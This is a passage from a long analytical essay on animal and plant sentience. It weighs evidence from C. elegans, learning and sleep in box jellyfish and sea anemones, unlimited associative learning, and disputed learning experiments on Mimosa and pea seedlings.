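| Flexible evaluation of things as good or bad | Perhaps | Learned preferences, changed response to salt |
| A body and self distinct from the world | Perhaps | Neurons that take account of the worm's own movement |
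| Intentionality, or experience that is about something | Not known | Little sign that it maps its body or surroundings |
| Selective attention | Not known | None |

The two hallmarks marked "yes" are also the easiest to meet. As further evidence of binding, Becerra and colleagues cite an attempt to measure *phi*, a quantity from integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it generates information as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Nobody can calculate phi for the real worm, because even if each of its 302 neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2^302 possible states, or about 8 × 10^90. Antonopoulos and colleagues (2016) therefore reduced 277 of the neurons to a network of six nodes, simulated it, and obtained a positive value for a simplified version of phi. But under the theory, systems with feedback generally have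 a positive phi, and the wiring map already shows that the worm's nervous system has extensive feedback. The simulation therefore adds little evidence for someone who accepts the theory and none for someone who rejects it.

The dispute over intentionality is partly about how worms look for food. In a new place, a worm crawls forward for a while and then turns in a roughly random direction. Mallatt and colleagues compare this to the sweeping of a plant's growing shoot, and argue that neither is conscious because no neural representation of the world guides it. Becerra and colleagues reply that fruit fly larvae search in the same way, although Mallatt regards fruit flies as conscious, as do Ginsburg and Jablonka. Either the larvae aren't conscious yet, or this kind of search is little evidence either way. If a larva passes other tests that the worm fails, the second answer is more natural,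 but then the worm's search shouldn't count as evidence against its being conscious either.

In *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, Weir quotes Charles Darwin's remark that earthworms, when their attention is engaged, neglect things they would otherwise notice. Darwin took this as a sign of "a mind of some kind". Shocked nematodes that ignore food fit this description, but the shock might dull their responses to everything. To show selective attention, an experimenter would need a worm that ignored one stimulus while responding normally to another of similar strength, then switched which one it ignored when its situation changed.

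Becerra and colleagues object that some theories are too demanding because they require information that an animal can use in planning, memory and decisions, whereas an animal might have a raw feeling without being able to use it for anything. This is possible, but it makes sentience in the worm harder to prove, because behaviour cannot reveal a feeling that makes no difference to what an animal can do. Becerra and colleagues do hold that consciousness must have some measurable effect, and they suggest checking whether estimates of phi drop sharply when worms fall asleep or receive an anaesthetic.

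### Andrews's case for presuming consciousness

Andrews argued in a 2024 article that scientists should begin by assuming that all animals are conscious. The argument starts with the worm and goes roughly as follows.

1. Andrews is confident that nematodes meet four of the eight criteria: they have nociceptors, brain regions that combine information, responses that painkillers alter, and associative learning. Even without the trade-offs, that counts as "substantial evidence" of sentience on the 2021 scale.
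2. Researchers have nevertheless long presumed that nematodes are unconscious. Andrews, in *New paper in Mind & Language*, describes three ways out. They can accept that worms are conscious, reject the markers that worms meet, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.
3. Andrews chooses the last. Researchers mostly look for markers in animals that they already take seriously, so the results partly reflect what they believed beforehand. They also tend to explain a marker away when it turns up in an animal they have already dismissed.
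4. Markers cannot rule any animal out. To treat the lack of a central nervous system as evidence against consciousness, for example, one must already know that consciousness requires such a system. Meanwhile the list of markers keeps growing. Oxytocin plays a part in social bonding in humans, and the worm has a relative of it, nemotocin, that affects learning and mating.
5. Only a secure theory of consciousness could show which animals are conscious. Present theories rest almost entirely on humans, and studying a wider range of animals would help to produce a better one. Scientists should therefore presume that every animal is conscious and ask *how* it is conscious, for example what its experience is like and what it responds to.

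Andrews offers the presumption that every animal is conscious as a working hypothesis. She rejects the method that yields the "substantial" grade, and does not claim that the markers prove worms are conscious.

The third step is persuasive as a complaint about how researchers choose what to study. According to Andrews, scientists assumed until about 1990 that *C. elegans* was too simple to learn, and they found out otherwise only when they tested it. But a bias in which animals get tested is a reason to test more animals, not by itself a reason to presume that they are conscious. A researcher can study how a worm responds to injury without assuming anything about whether the injury hurts.

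The presumption that every animal is conscious covers sponges, which have no neurons, but not plants or single cells, some of which respond to their surroundings in more varied ways than sponges do. If the presumption rests on our ignorance of what consciousness requires, there is no obvious reason to limit it to animals.

### How strictly to read the criteria

Zalucki and colleagues judge that the worm meets five of the eight criteria, Andrews four and Birch one. They disagree more about what it takes to meet a criterion than about what worms do. For example, Andrews's evidence of learning covers taste, smell, temperature and oxygen, but much of it is simple conditioning, which Birch's team no longer counts.

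In a 2025 reply, *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the checklist is crude and suggest replacing the yes-or-no count with scores. An animal might earn up to two points for seeking out painkillers and one for each of the other criteria, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points available. For illustration, if the worm got full marks for nociceptors and for combining information, a quarter of a point each for its response to morphine and its simple learning, and nothing else, it would have 2.5 points out of 9, or 28 per cent. Under the yes-or-no count, meeting those four criteria out of eight would give it 50 per cent. The scores are open to dispute, but they would at least make the disagreement visible.

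Fischer and colleagues also discuss people and animals that most people agree are not conscious but that meet some of the criteria. An unconscious person still has nociceptors, brain regions that combine information, and responses that painkillers alter. Cats that have lost the upper part of their brains can still learn simple associations. Together, these cases meet all four criteria that Andrews counts for the worm. They show that meeting the criteria is compatible with feeling nothing at the time. The criteria still have some value, since an unconscious person usually does have the capacity to feel and will feel again on waking.

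Their defence of the original scale is harder to reconcile with excluding the worm. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to some birds, and by their reckoning birds then met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence. They argue that this was the right decision, so meeting five is more than enough to justify precautions for insects. But by Andrews's count, the evidence for sentience in the worm is now better than the evidence for birds was then. Anyone who accepts the argument but wants to exclude worms has to read the criteria more strictly, or hold that birds were more likely to be sentient to begin with.

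### What would change each side's mind

Birch's team holds that sentience would be unlikely if good experiments failed to find the markers. Fischer and colleagues agree that a trait should count against an animal's sentience if it has been shown to be absent, but not if nobody has looked for it. The philosopher Michael Tye goes further and treats the worm's small number of neurons as a reason to discount its behaviour as evidence of consciousness. Andrews accepts none of these arguments unless a theory explains why consciousness needs the missing trait.

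Branding traces the disagreement to how people choose markers. Someone who starts from human behaviour and looks for similar things elsewhere may miss minds that are very unlike ours. Someone who thinks that consciousness has a particular function can test for that function and treat its absence as evidence against consciousness. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, takes the second approach, proposing that conscious perception makes a cluster of abilities easier. Candidates include trace conditioning, learning across different senses, and quickly reversing what one has learned. But as Branding points out, consciousness might have different functions in different animals, and nobody can check this without knowing which animals are conscious.

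Still, if finding a marker makes sentience more likely, not finding it must make sentience at least slightly less likely, so Andrews cannot be right that a missing marker is no evidence. How much less likely depends on how common the marker is among sentient animals. The comparison below uses the invented marker from the earlier example and a rarer one, again for an animal that starts with a 10 per cent chance of being sentient.

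| | Common marker | Rare marker |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient animals that show it | 90% | 10% |
| Non-sentient animals that show it | 45% | 5% |
| Chance of sentience if found | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of sentience if absent | 2% | 9.5% |

Both markers are equally good evidence of sentience when present. The absence of the first nearly rules sentience out, while the absence of the second is only weak evidence against it. Birch's position makes most sense if the known markers are like the first. Andrews's makes most sense if they are like the second, and most conscious animals lack them because researchers modelled the markers on humans and their relatives.

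Becerra and colleagues suggest an experiment that would make the difference clear. The worms that failed at trace conditioning might do better if they had to predict a real threat, such as a bacterium that makes them ill. If they succeeded, it would be much harder to deny that they meet the seventh criterion, even on a strict reading. If they failed repeatedly with well-chosen stimuli, Birch's side would think sentience less likely, while Andrews would ask why a worm must remember across a gap between stimuli to be conscious.

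## Jellyfish and sea anemones: learning and sleep without a brain

*C. elegans* has a ring of neurons that some researchers call a brain, but jellyfish and sea anemones have nothing that looks like one. Like corals and the small freshwater polyp *Hydra*, they are cnidarians, the sister group of the bilaterians, which include worms, insects and people. Two experiments from 2023 suggest that cnidarians can learn to connect one event with another. Most biologists had long thought that cnidarians could learn only in the simplest ways, such as getting used to a repeated touch. Other researchers have found that cnidarians sleep.

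### Nerve nets and rhopalia

Many of a cnidarian's neurons form a nerve net, a mesh of cells spread through the body instead of gathered into a cord or a brain. Excitation can spread through the net in all directions from a single point. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) compares real nets with an imaginary random one and finds large differences, although textbooks often describe the wiring as random. The starlet sea anemone, *Nematostella vectensis*, has at least 18 types of neuron, and many of them grow their branches in preferred directions. *Hydra* has two nets, and neurons in the inner one connect only to their immediate neighbours. Some jellyfish synapses conduct equally well both ways, as textbooks suggest, but in one tube-dwelling relative of the anemones only about 3 per cent of the synapses between neurons do.

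Many jellyfish also have dense clusters of neurons, called rhopalia, around the rim of the bell. *Do jellyfish have central nervous systems* argues that they do. In animals with brains, the neurons that combine information before the muscles act tend to sit close to the main sense organs. Rhopalia are in the same position and do the same job. A jellyfish has no front end and can meet an obstacle on any side, so it needs several such centres. Most of the familiar saucer-shaped jellyfish stop swimming when researchers cut off all their rhopalia, although their muscles still respond to outside stimulation. The second of the eight criteria for sentience asks for brain regions that combine information from different senses, so whether a jellyfish meets it depends partly on whether a rhopalium counts as a brain region.

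Box jellyfish have the most elaborate rhopalia. The Caribbean species *Tripedalia cystophora* is about a centimetre across and has four rhopalia with six eyes each, 24 in all. Two of the six have lenses and resemble the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. Each rhopalium also contains a pacemaker that triggers the bell's pulses.

Each rhopalium has about a thousand neurons, according to Jan Bielecki, who led the learning experiment. That makes about 4,000 in the four rhopalia alone, more than ten times as many as the worm has in its entire body. The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) also gives about a thousand for each rhopalium, but it opens with the often-repeated figure of a thousand for the whole animal.

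### A jellyfish in a striped tank

*Tripedalia* hunts tiny crustaceans among mangrove roots that can tear its thin skin. It misses prey if it turns away from a root too early and hits the root if it turns too late. It judges distance by contrast, because distant roots fade into the water. But rain or algae can cloud the water and make nearby roots look faint too, so a jellyfish that always treated faint roots as distant would keep hitting them.

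Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues recreated this problem in a round tank. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* describes the main test, in which 12 jellyfish swam inside a wall of pale grey and white stripes. At first they behaved as if the stripes were distant roots and bumped into the wall about 1.8 times a minute. By the last couple of minutes of the 7.5-minute trial, they hit it only 0.78 times a minute, and their average distance from it had grown from about 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres. They also made about four times as many quick turns away from the wall, according to Oceanbites' *Thinking out of the box*.

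Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* describes two comparisons the researchers ran. Jellyfish surrounded by bold black and white stripes never hit the wall, and their behaviour did not change. Jellyfish surrounded by plain grey kept hitting it until the end. So tiredness or growing used to captivity does not explain the improvement in the original tank, because either should have affected the jellyfish in the plain tank too.

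The plain grey tank does not rule out sensitisation, though. A few knocks might make a jellyfish dodge anything it sees, even things unrelated to the knocks. There was nothing to see in the plain tank, so sensitisation would not have helped a jellyfish avoid knocks there. The right control would be a jellyfish that received the same number of knocks while it was nowhere near a stripe, but this is hard to arrange with an animal that swims freely.

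The team also cut rhopalia off jellyfish and placed them in front of a screen on which pale grey bars moved. At first, the rhopalia did not respond. The researchers then paired the bars with a weak electric pulse, as a stand-in for a collision. After training, the bars made the rhopalia fire in the rapid bursts that normally make a jellyfish turn away. According to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*, five training sessions were enough, and when the bars and pulses did not coincide, the rhopalia responded no more than usual. The swimming experiment lacked this unpaired control, which makes the case for associative learning much stronger. The experiment does assume that an electric pulse affects a rhopalium in the same way as a bump.

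In *Jellyfish shown to learn from past experience for the first time* (2023), Garm says that jellyfish learn after three to five failed turns, about as many as a fruit fly or a mouse needs. At the initial rate of 1.8 bumps a minute, that would take two or three minutes.

Outside experts mostly found the result plausible but wanted more evidence. Björn Brembs says that the experiment used few animals and that they varied a lot, but that one with more jellyfish could convince him. The neuroscientist Catharine Rankin wants to know whether the jellyfish would stop avoiding the stripes after seeing them many times without a collision. Christie Sahley, who has studied learning in other simple animals, would test how long the memory lasts. The behavioural biologist Ken Cheng is more positive. In a commentary, *Associative learning* (2023), Cheng treats the result as operant conditioning and notes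 that nobody had convincingly shown this in a cnidarian before. The experiment on the severed rhopalium shows classical conditioning instead, because the rhopalium can't swim away from anything.

The result can be described as the jellyfish learning that faint stripes mean a collision, or as collisions lowering the contrast at which it starts to turn. Both descriptions may be true, but the second makes the learning sound more like adjusting a thermostat. The difference matters for the test of representation that bumblebees passed when they avoided a hot feeder before they could feel the heat. The jellyfish also turns before it feels the wall, and so, in a sense, does a severed rhopalium. If so little is needed to pass, the impressive part of the bee experiment must be that the bees weighed the expected heat against the expected sugar. An experimenter could look for this in jellyfish by putting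 prey close to the stripes and testing whether hungrier animals accept more collisions.

### Conditioning a sea anemone

Sea anemones have no rhopalia or eyes, so they are a harder test of what a nerve net can do. Before 2023, the evidence that they could learn associations was thin. In a 1975 experiment, an anemone reportedly learned to contract in response to a light paired with an electric shock, but later researchers did not reproduce the result. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a literature survey, endorses earlier reviewers' conclusion that cnidarians do not learn associations.

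Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, tried again with the starlet sea anemone, which can detect light without eyes. They used a light as the neutral stimulus and a shock of about six volts, delivered for about a second through needles near the mouth. The shock makes the anemone pull in its tentacles, and it takes up to three minutes to stretch out again. One group received the light and the shock together 20 times over 50 minutes. A second group received the same number of lights and shocks, but never at the same time. A third received only the light and a fourth only the shock. Ten minutes after training, the researchers turned on the light alone for a minute and filmed the anemones. Whoever scored the films did not know which group each anemone was in.

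| Group | Anemones that pulled back from the light |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19% |
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at different times | 30% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |

Each group contained 36 animals. The most important comparison is between 72 and 30 per cent, because both groups received the same lights and shocks and only the timing differed. General arousal may account for a little of the 30 per cent, but it can't explain the difference between the groups.

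The team then repeated the test with 84 paired and 82 unpaired animals, using software to track their length. The software counted a response only when an animal shortened by more than a tenth, so it missed some small movements that a trained observer would notice. The figures fell to 49 per cent for paired animals and 24 per cent for unpaired ones, but the paired group still responded about twice as often. The anemone experiment was better controlled than the jellyfish one and used many more animals. It does not show how long the memory lasts, because the test came only ten minutes after training.

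Both results would have counted towards the 2021 version of the seventh criterion, associative learning, but the stricter version excludes simple pairings like the anemone's light and shock. Birch's *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of a book by Ginsburg and Jablonka, discusses experiments in which people acquired conditioned fear of things they had not consciously seen. An anemone might likewise learn to pull back from a light without being aware of anything.

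### Sleep without a brain

The upside-down jellyfish, *Cassiopea*, lives in shallow water and pulses its bell all day to keep water moving over its tissues. In 2017, researchers reported that it sleeps, which was the first evidence of sleep in an animal without a central nervous system. *Looking back*, a review of the evolution of sleep, describes the three changes in behaviour that led them to this conclusion. The jellyfish pulsed more slowly at night. It also took a stronger stimulus to get a response, which distinguishes sleep from merely being still. When the researchers kept the jellyfish awake for the last six hours of the night, it made up for the lost sleep the next morning, which shows that it needs sleep.

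In a larger study, Raphaël Aguillon, Lior Appelbaum and colleagues compared *Cassiopea andromeda*, both in the laboratory and in the wild, with laboratory *Nematostella*. Nature Asia's *Evolution* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that both species sleep for about a third of the day. The jellyfish sleeps at night and naps briefly around noon, while the anemone sleeps mostly by day. Light and a growing need for sleep control when the jellyfish sleeps, whereas the anemone relies on an internal clock along with the same growing need. The jellyfish slows only modestly when it sleeps, from about 36 pulses a minute to about 30. The Independent's *This sea animal may settle a long-running debate* describes its midday nap as a way of catching up after a disturbed night. In Azrieli Foundation's *What are the Secrets of Spineless Sleepers?*, Aguillon compares the need for sleep to the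 tiredness of someone who goes to a party and puts off going to bed, which builds up until they have to sleep.

The researchers also found that DNA damage in the animals' neurons rose while the animals were awake, rose further when they were kept awake, and fell when they slept. The animals also slept more after the researchers damaged their DNA by other means. ScienceAlert adds that melatonin, a hormone that helps to regulate sleep in people, made the animals sleep more and reduced the damage. The sleep researcher Philippe Mourrain, who was not involved, sees this as confirmation that sleep gives the body time for essential maintenance, according to Scientific American's *Jellyfish and Sea Anemones Sleep Just Like Us*. Anglia Ruskin University's *What an ancient jellyfish can teach us about sleep* mentions a similar finding in animals with brains, from a 2016 study in which some kinds of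 DNA break healed faster in sleeping mice.

Jellyfish may also share some of the chemistry of sleep with other animals. In *Sleeping upside-down*, Abrams, Ohdera and colleagues (2025) kept the jellyfish *Cassiopea xamachana* awake and found that the activity of one gene changed greatly in the clusters of neurons around its rim. The gene makes part of a protein that resembles the receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical that neurons use as a signal. When the researchers reduced the gene's activity, the jellyfish slept during the day, so the protein normally helps keep it awake.

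Sleep does not show that an animal is ever conscious, even if people lose consciousness when they fall asleep. An animal could show all three signs of sleep, becoming slower, harder to rouse and then slow again after a bad night, without ever having felt anything. Even in people, sleep does not always stop experience, because people dream.

Sleep is evidence of sentience only if feeling animals are more likely to sleep than unfeeling ones. If neurons build up damage while they are active and need quiet periods to repair it, any animal with neurons has a reason to sleep, whether or not it feels. Sleep would then be about as common among unfeeling animals as among feeling ones, so finding it would hardly change the odds of sentience. Aguillon and colleagues' results lend some support to this explanation of sleep. They also want to know whether the nervous system as a whole needs sleep or each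 cell needs it individually. If each cell does, sleep is even less closely connected with experience.

Sleep does show that a nerve net can switch the whole animal between distinct states. This meets one of the hallmarks of consciousness that Becerra and colleagues applied to the worm, so nobody can now exclude cnidarians for having neurons too scattered to act together.

### Unlimited associative learning

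If simple conditioning is too easy a test, a more demanding kind of learning might be a better one. Ginsburg and Jablonka have proposed unlimited associative learning. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) sets out the argument with an analogy to the origin of life.

Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of features that would together be enough for it, such as a boundary, a metabolism and a way to store information. The chemist Tibor Gánti and the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry looked for a single property that could not have arisen without all of these features. They proposed unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on an open-ended range of variations, as DNA does. Anyone who finds unlimited heredity can conclude that life has already evolved, without first defining life.

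Ginsburg and Jablonka try to do the same for consciousness. They begin with eight features that, in their view, most researchers would accept as jointly enough for experience in a living thing:

- information that many parts of the nervous system can use
- perception of whole objects, not just separate features
- selective attention
- representation of the world and the body
- integration of information over time
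- a system for evaluating things as good or bad
- agency in a body
- a distinction between self and other

They then argue that unlimited associative learning could not have evolved without all eight. For example, an animal that learns about a pattern must combine the pattern's parts, and one that learns from its own actions must distinguish what it did from what happened to it.

"Unlimited" means that the possible associations are so numerous that no animal could form them all in its lifetime, not that the animal can learn anything. The table compares the two 2023 experiments with each of this kind of learning's five features.

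| Feature | What the animal must do | Box jellyfish | Sea anemone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Learn about a combination of features as a whole | Not tested, since contrast was the only cue it needed | Not tested, since the signal was a plain light |
| Novel stimuli | Learn about something that had no meaning for it before | Only partly, since it already avoids darker stripes | Perhaps, since few animals pulled back from the light before training |
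| Second-order conditioning | Use a signal it has learned to learn about another | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trace conditioning | Connect two events with a gap between them | Not tested, since the stripes stayed in view | Not tested, since the light and the shock came together |
| Easily rewritten value | Quickly change how it treats a stimulus when its consequences change | Perhaps, since it seems to adjust to the water each day | Not tested |

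Neither animal has clearly shown any of the five features, mostly because the experiments haven't been done. The worm has failed at trace conditioning, but the cnidarian studies don't include a test of it. An anemone would be convenient to test because the signal could be a light, which, unlike a smell, stops at once. An experimenter would only need to leave a few seconds of darkness between the light and the shock, and check that the anemone's light-sensitive cells had returned to their resting state before the shock. Rankin's proposed test, showing a trained jellyfish the same stripes without any collisions, would be a first step towards testing for the fifth feature.

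Birch and his co-authors predict that the five features tend to occur together because they depend on overlapping mechanisms. If they are right, success at trace conditioning would make it more likely that anemones have the other features. Researchers have tested the features only separately, even in bees and fruit flies, which Ginsburg and Jablonka think probably have all five.

So far, jellyfish and anemones have shown only what Ginsburg and Jablonka call limited associative learning. *Consciousness*, a 2025 statement of their view, holds that this does not entail consciousness, and attributes unlimited associative learning to all the vertebrates that researchers have tested, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. As with the worm, the absence of the unlimited kind would not show that jellyfish feel nothing. Ginsburg and Jablonka, in a 2020 paper with Birch, expect a grey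 area between clearly conscious and clearly unconscious animals. Their speculation about the white noise of early nerve nets suggests that they would put cnidarians in it.

The argument has two weak points. The first is the claim that the eight features are enough for consciousness. Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that a mental state is conscious only if the animal also represents that state to itself, so on their view even an animal with unlimited associative learning might feel nothing. The second is the claim that the learning requires the features. Birch and his co-authors suggest testing this link in people. If they are right, a person should be unable to learn in any of these demanding ways about an image shown too briefly to notice, although simple conditioning to it might still work. If someone did learn in one of the demanding ways, such learning would be much weaker evidence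 of consciousness in any animal.

Feinberg and Mallatt also trace consciousness in vertebrates back to the Cambrian period, over 485 million years ago, but their argument emphasises nervous systems that map the body and the world through several levels of processing. The striped-tank experiment gives no evidence of such a map, because a jellyfish could learn to avoid the wall using only a measure of contrast. If a cnidarian did have such a map, it would more likely be in a rhopalium with image-forming eyes than in an anemone's nerve net.

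### One subject, four or none?

The severed rhopalia make it unclear how many subjects of experience a box jellyfish might contain, a problem that hardly arises for the worm. If each rhopalium can learn by itself, and if learning were a sign of feeling, there might be four subjects, each with six eyes. There might also be only one, or none.

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about octopuses, whose arms do much of their own processing. According to *Minding the gut*, Sidney Carls-Diamante argues that the arms are cognitive structures in their own right and have a form of consciousness. A rhopalium has far fewer neurons than an octopus arm, but it has eyes and, as far as anyone knows, no central brain controls it.

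A body part's ability to learn after it is cut off is poor evidence that it was a separate subject beforehand. Rat spinal cords can also be conditioned once they are cut off from the brain, and few people conclude that every rat contains two subjects. In hydrozoan jellyfish, whose nervous system is more spread out, tiny pieces of the body keep swimming after they are cut out. *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function* notes that the same parts join in more complex behaviour when they are attached. If every piece that could act by itself counted as a subject, the number of subjects in a hydrozoan would depend on how finely it was cut.

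A better guide is how closely the parts work together in the intact animal. Stöckl, Petie and Nilsson (2011), in *Setting the Pace*, investigated this by filming tethered *Tripedalia* with all four rhopalia and again after removing three. Animals with one rhopalium still pulsed, but less often. When the lights went off, for example, they averaged 1.37 pulses a second, compared with 1.73 for intact animals. The researchers then simulated ways the pacemakers might interact. The results favoured a strong link, in which the first pacemaker to fire triggers a pulse and resets the others. The signal takes no more than about 25 milliseconds to cross the bell. However, simple models with four pacemakers produced too few long pauses, so something else must also influence the rhythm.

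The pacemakers are closely coordinated, but a resetting signal conveys only that one of them has fired, not what its eyes detected. The nerve ring joining the rhopalia contains several pathways, though, and may carry more information.

Steering offers better evidence of unity. To turn, the jellyfish changes the shape of the velarium, a thin sheet of muscle around the opening of the bell, so that the water leaves at an angle. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* describes how the side of the bell facing an obstacle also contracts later. In *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish*, animals with three rhopalia still steered according to where the visual pattern was, but animals with only one did not. So the intact animal can do something that a single rhopalium cannot. But this doesn't require the information to come together anywhere. Each rhopalium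 might act mainly on the nearest muscle, and these local effects could together produce the turn.

Gaëlle Botton-Amiot, who led the anemone experiment, has asked whether a jellyfish that loses one rhopalium forgets what that rhopalium learned, or whether the others remember it. An experimenter could test this without first removing a rhopalium. They could tether a jellyfish, show grey bars to just one rhopalium while giving it the electric pulse, and then show the bars to the other three. If those three responded as though they had been trained, the animal would have a shared memory, and it would be more natural to think of it as a single subject, if it is a subject at all. If they ignored the bars, each rhopalium would have its own memories, and the case for four subjects would be stronger. Sleep might provide another test, because if one rhopalium could sleep while another stayed awake,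 it would be harder to describe the animal as having a single waking state.

None of this would show that a jellyfish contains any subject of experience. The four-subject view assumes that a rhopalium's learning involves feeling, which simple conditioning does not establish. On present evidence, "none" is at least as good an answer as "one" or "four". The number would matter a great deal if jellyfish could suffer, though, because an injury that affected the whole animal might hurt one subject or four.

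The question is stranger for sea anemones, which have no rhopalia to count. Botton-Amiot and her co-authors do not know where in the body an anemone stores what it has learned, or how it retrieves it. The memory might lie in a few neurons near the mouth, where the anemone was shocked, or across much of the nerve net. If it is spread out, perhaps only the animal as a whole could be doing the learning.

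## Plants: disputed learning, electrical signals and anaesthesia

Unlike sea anemones, which have a nerve net, plants have no neurons. Some biologists and philosophers still think plants may be sentient. They point to experiments in which plants seem to learn, send electrical signals from a wound, and stop moving under anaesthetics that make people unconscious.

### Dropping a sensitive plant

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves within seconds of a touch. Folding probably protects it from animals that eat leaves, but photosynthesis falls by up to 40 per cent while the leaves are closed. A plant that folded at every harmless jolt would therefore waste a lot of light. In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014) tested whether the plant could learn to ignore a harmless jolt.

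They fixed each potted plant in a holder on an upright rail and let it fall 15 centimetres onto foam. At first, the fall made all the leaves close. They then gave 56 plants seven series of 60 drops in one day, with five or ten seconds between drops. Some leaves began to reopen after four to six drops, and by the end of the day the drops no longer made them close. Plants kept in dim light, which have the least light to spare, stopped closing their leaves sooner than plants kept in brighter light.

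Fatigue could also explain why the leaves stopped closing. A leaf folds when cells in the joint at its base lose water, and it cannot fold again until they have refilled. To test for fatigue, the researchers shook the plants for five seconds after the last series of falls, and the leaves still folded. *Learning in Plants* describes an older experiment in which leaves that had stopped responding to drops of water still closed when touched with a finger.

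The shaking test does not rule out sensory adaptation, though. The cells that detect a fall may have stopped responding to it while still responding to a shake, which is a different and perhaps stronger stimulus. Dishabituation, here a return of the response to falls after the shaking, would have been evidence against this, but when the researchers dropped the plants again ten minutes later, the leaves stayed as open as before. Gagliano and colleagues take this to mean that the plants could tell a fall from a shake, but the result would be the same if the cells had stopped responding to falls.

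Biegler argued in a 2017 comment that the evidence for habituation was insufficient and that the plants might have been exhausted. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017), in *Plants learn and remember*, replied that exhausted plants could not have folded their leaves when shaken, and that Biegler had offered no new data. They also wrote that the plants responded to the drop again after the shake, and that this ruled out sensory adaptation. But the 2014 measurements show the leaves staying open when the plants were dropped after the shake.

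Better evidence comes from wild plants in Costa Rica. *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021) reports that their leaves gradually stopped closing when touched very lightly, but kept closing when damaged as if by a browsing animal. Fatigue should have stopped the leaves from closing in both cases. Plants that had received the light touches 15 days earlier also stopped responding sooner the second time, and sensory adaptation is unlikely to last that long.

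The best-known claim from the 2014 experiment is that *Mimosa* remembers for a month. The researchers retested 26 plants, including about ten controls, after leaving them undisturbed for 28 days. In the meantime, they had moved each plant from dim light to bright or the reverse. At the end of the first new series of drops, the leaves of the trained plants were at least as open as at the end of training.

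But the researchers measured the leaves only after all 60 drops, and these plants can begin to ignore the drops after four to six. Plants that had forgotten everything could have learned again by then. The plants that moved from dim to bright light did no better after a month than in their first series, when they had nothing to remember. The plants that moved to dim light did improve, but dim light makes *Mimosa* ignore the drops faster anyway. The control plants received only one drop, so we can't tell from them how untrained plants of the same age would have responded to 60. Measuring how far the leaves closed at the first drop would have been a better test.

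So *Mimosa* very probably habituates, and may remember for a couple of weeks. This is hardly evidence of feeling, because habituation is not among the eight criteria for sentience and requires only that some step between the stimulus and the response weakens with use.

*Mimosa* also seems to make a trade-off. Earlier researchers found that it takes more risks with its leaves in dim light, when it needs the available light more. The barrier experiments with *C. elegans* showed that a very simple mechanism can produce this kind of trade-off. In a plant, a shortage of light might simply change how readily the leaf joints respond.

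### Peas in a maze

Learning that one event predicts another would be a bigger step. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported that pea seedlings can do this. Pea seedlings grow towards blue light, but a breeze does not seem to affect their direction. The researchers kept each seedling in the dark at the foot of a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew from one arm for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings, and always in the opposite arm for others. It moved between the arms in an irregular order, so only the fan predicted where it would appear.

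By the fourth day the seedlings had almost reached the fork. The researchers left 19 of them undisturbed in the dark, and all 19 grew into the arm where the light had last appeared. They gave the other 26 the fan without the light, placing it so that it predicted light in the other arm. Of the seedlings trained with the fan and light in the same arm, 62 per cent grew towards the fan, while 69 per cent of those trained with them in opposite arms grew away from it.

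A simple attraction to moving air cannot explain this, because the two groups went opposite ways. But Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, suggests that the fan disrupted the seedlings' growth towards the last light and left them to grow at random. Each group had 13 seedlings, so the percentages represent 8 and 9 plants. Together, 17 of 26 seedlings grew into the arm where the fan's position indicated light. If each seedling had been equally likely to grow into either arm, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in six. The result is striking only in comparison with the undisturbed seedlings, none of which grew away from the last light. A group for which the fan and the light were unrelated would have distinguished learning from disruption, but the experiment did not include one.

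In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, Gagliano and colleagues found the effect again in plants trained during their day, but not in plants trained at other times. They concluded that peas learn only when light would normally be available. But at those other times even the undisturbed seedlings no longer grew reliably towards where the light had last been, so the failure may have had nothing to do with learning.

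Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, and someone with no other role in it recorded which way they had grown. The table covers the four main groups and, for 2016, includes only plants trained during their day.

| | 2016 experiments | 2020 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Plants counted | 73 | 203 |
| Who recorded the direction of growth | The experimenters | An observer who did not know the groups |
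| Undisturbed seedlings | All grew towards the last light | Only a slight tendency to do so |
| Effect of the fan after training | Statistically significant | Not significant |

Markel began with 480 plants, including some in extra control groups, and excluded about 40 per cent of them because they grew too fast or too slowly.

In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied that Markel's experiment could not have detected learning because light barely affected which way the peas grew, whereas food always made Pavlov's dogs salivate. They suspected that stray light had interfered with the plants' responses, because Markel's mazes stood close together in a small cabinet, while their own were about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room.

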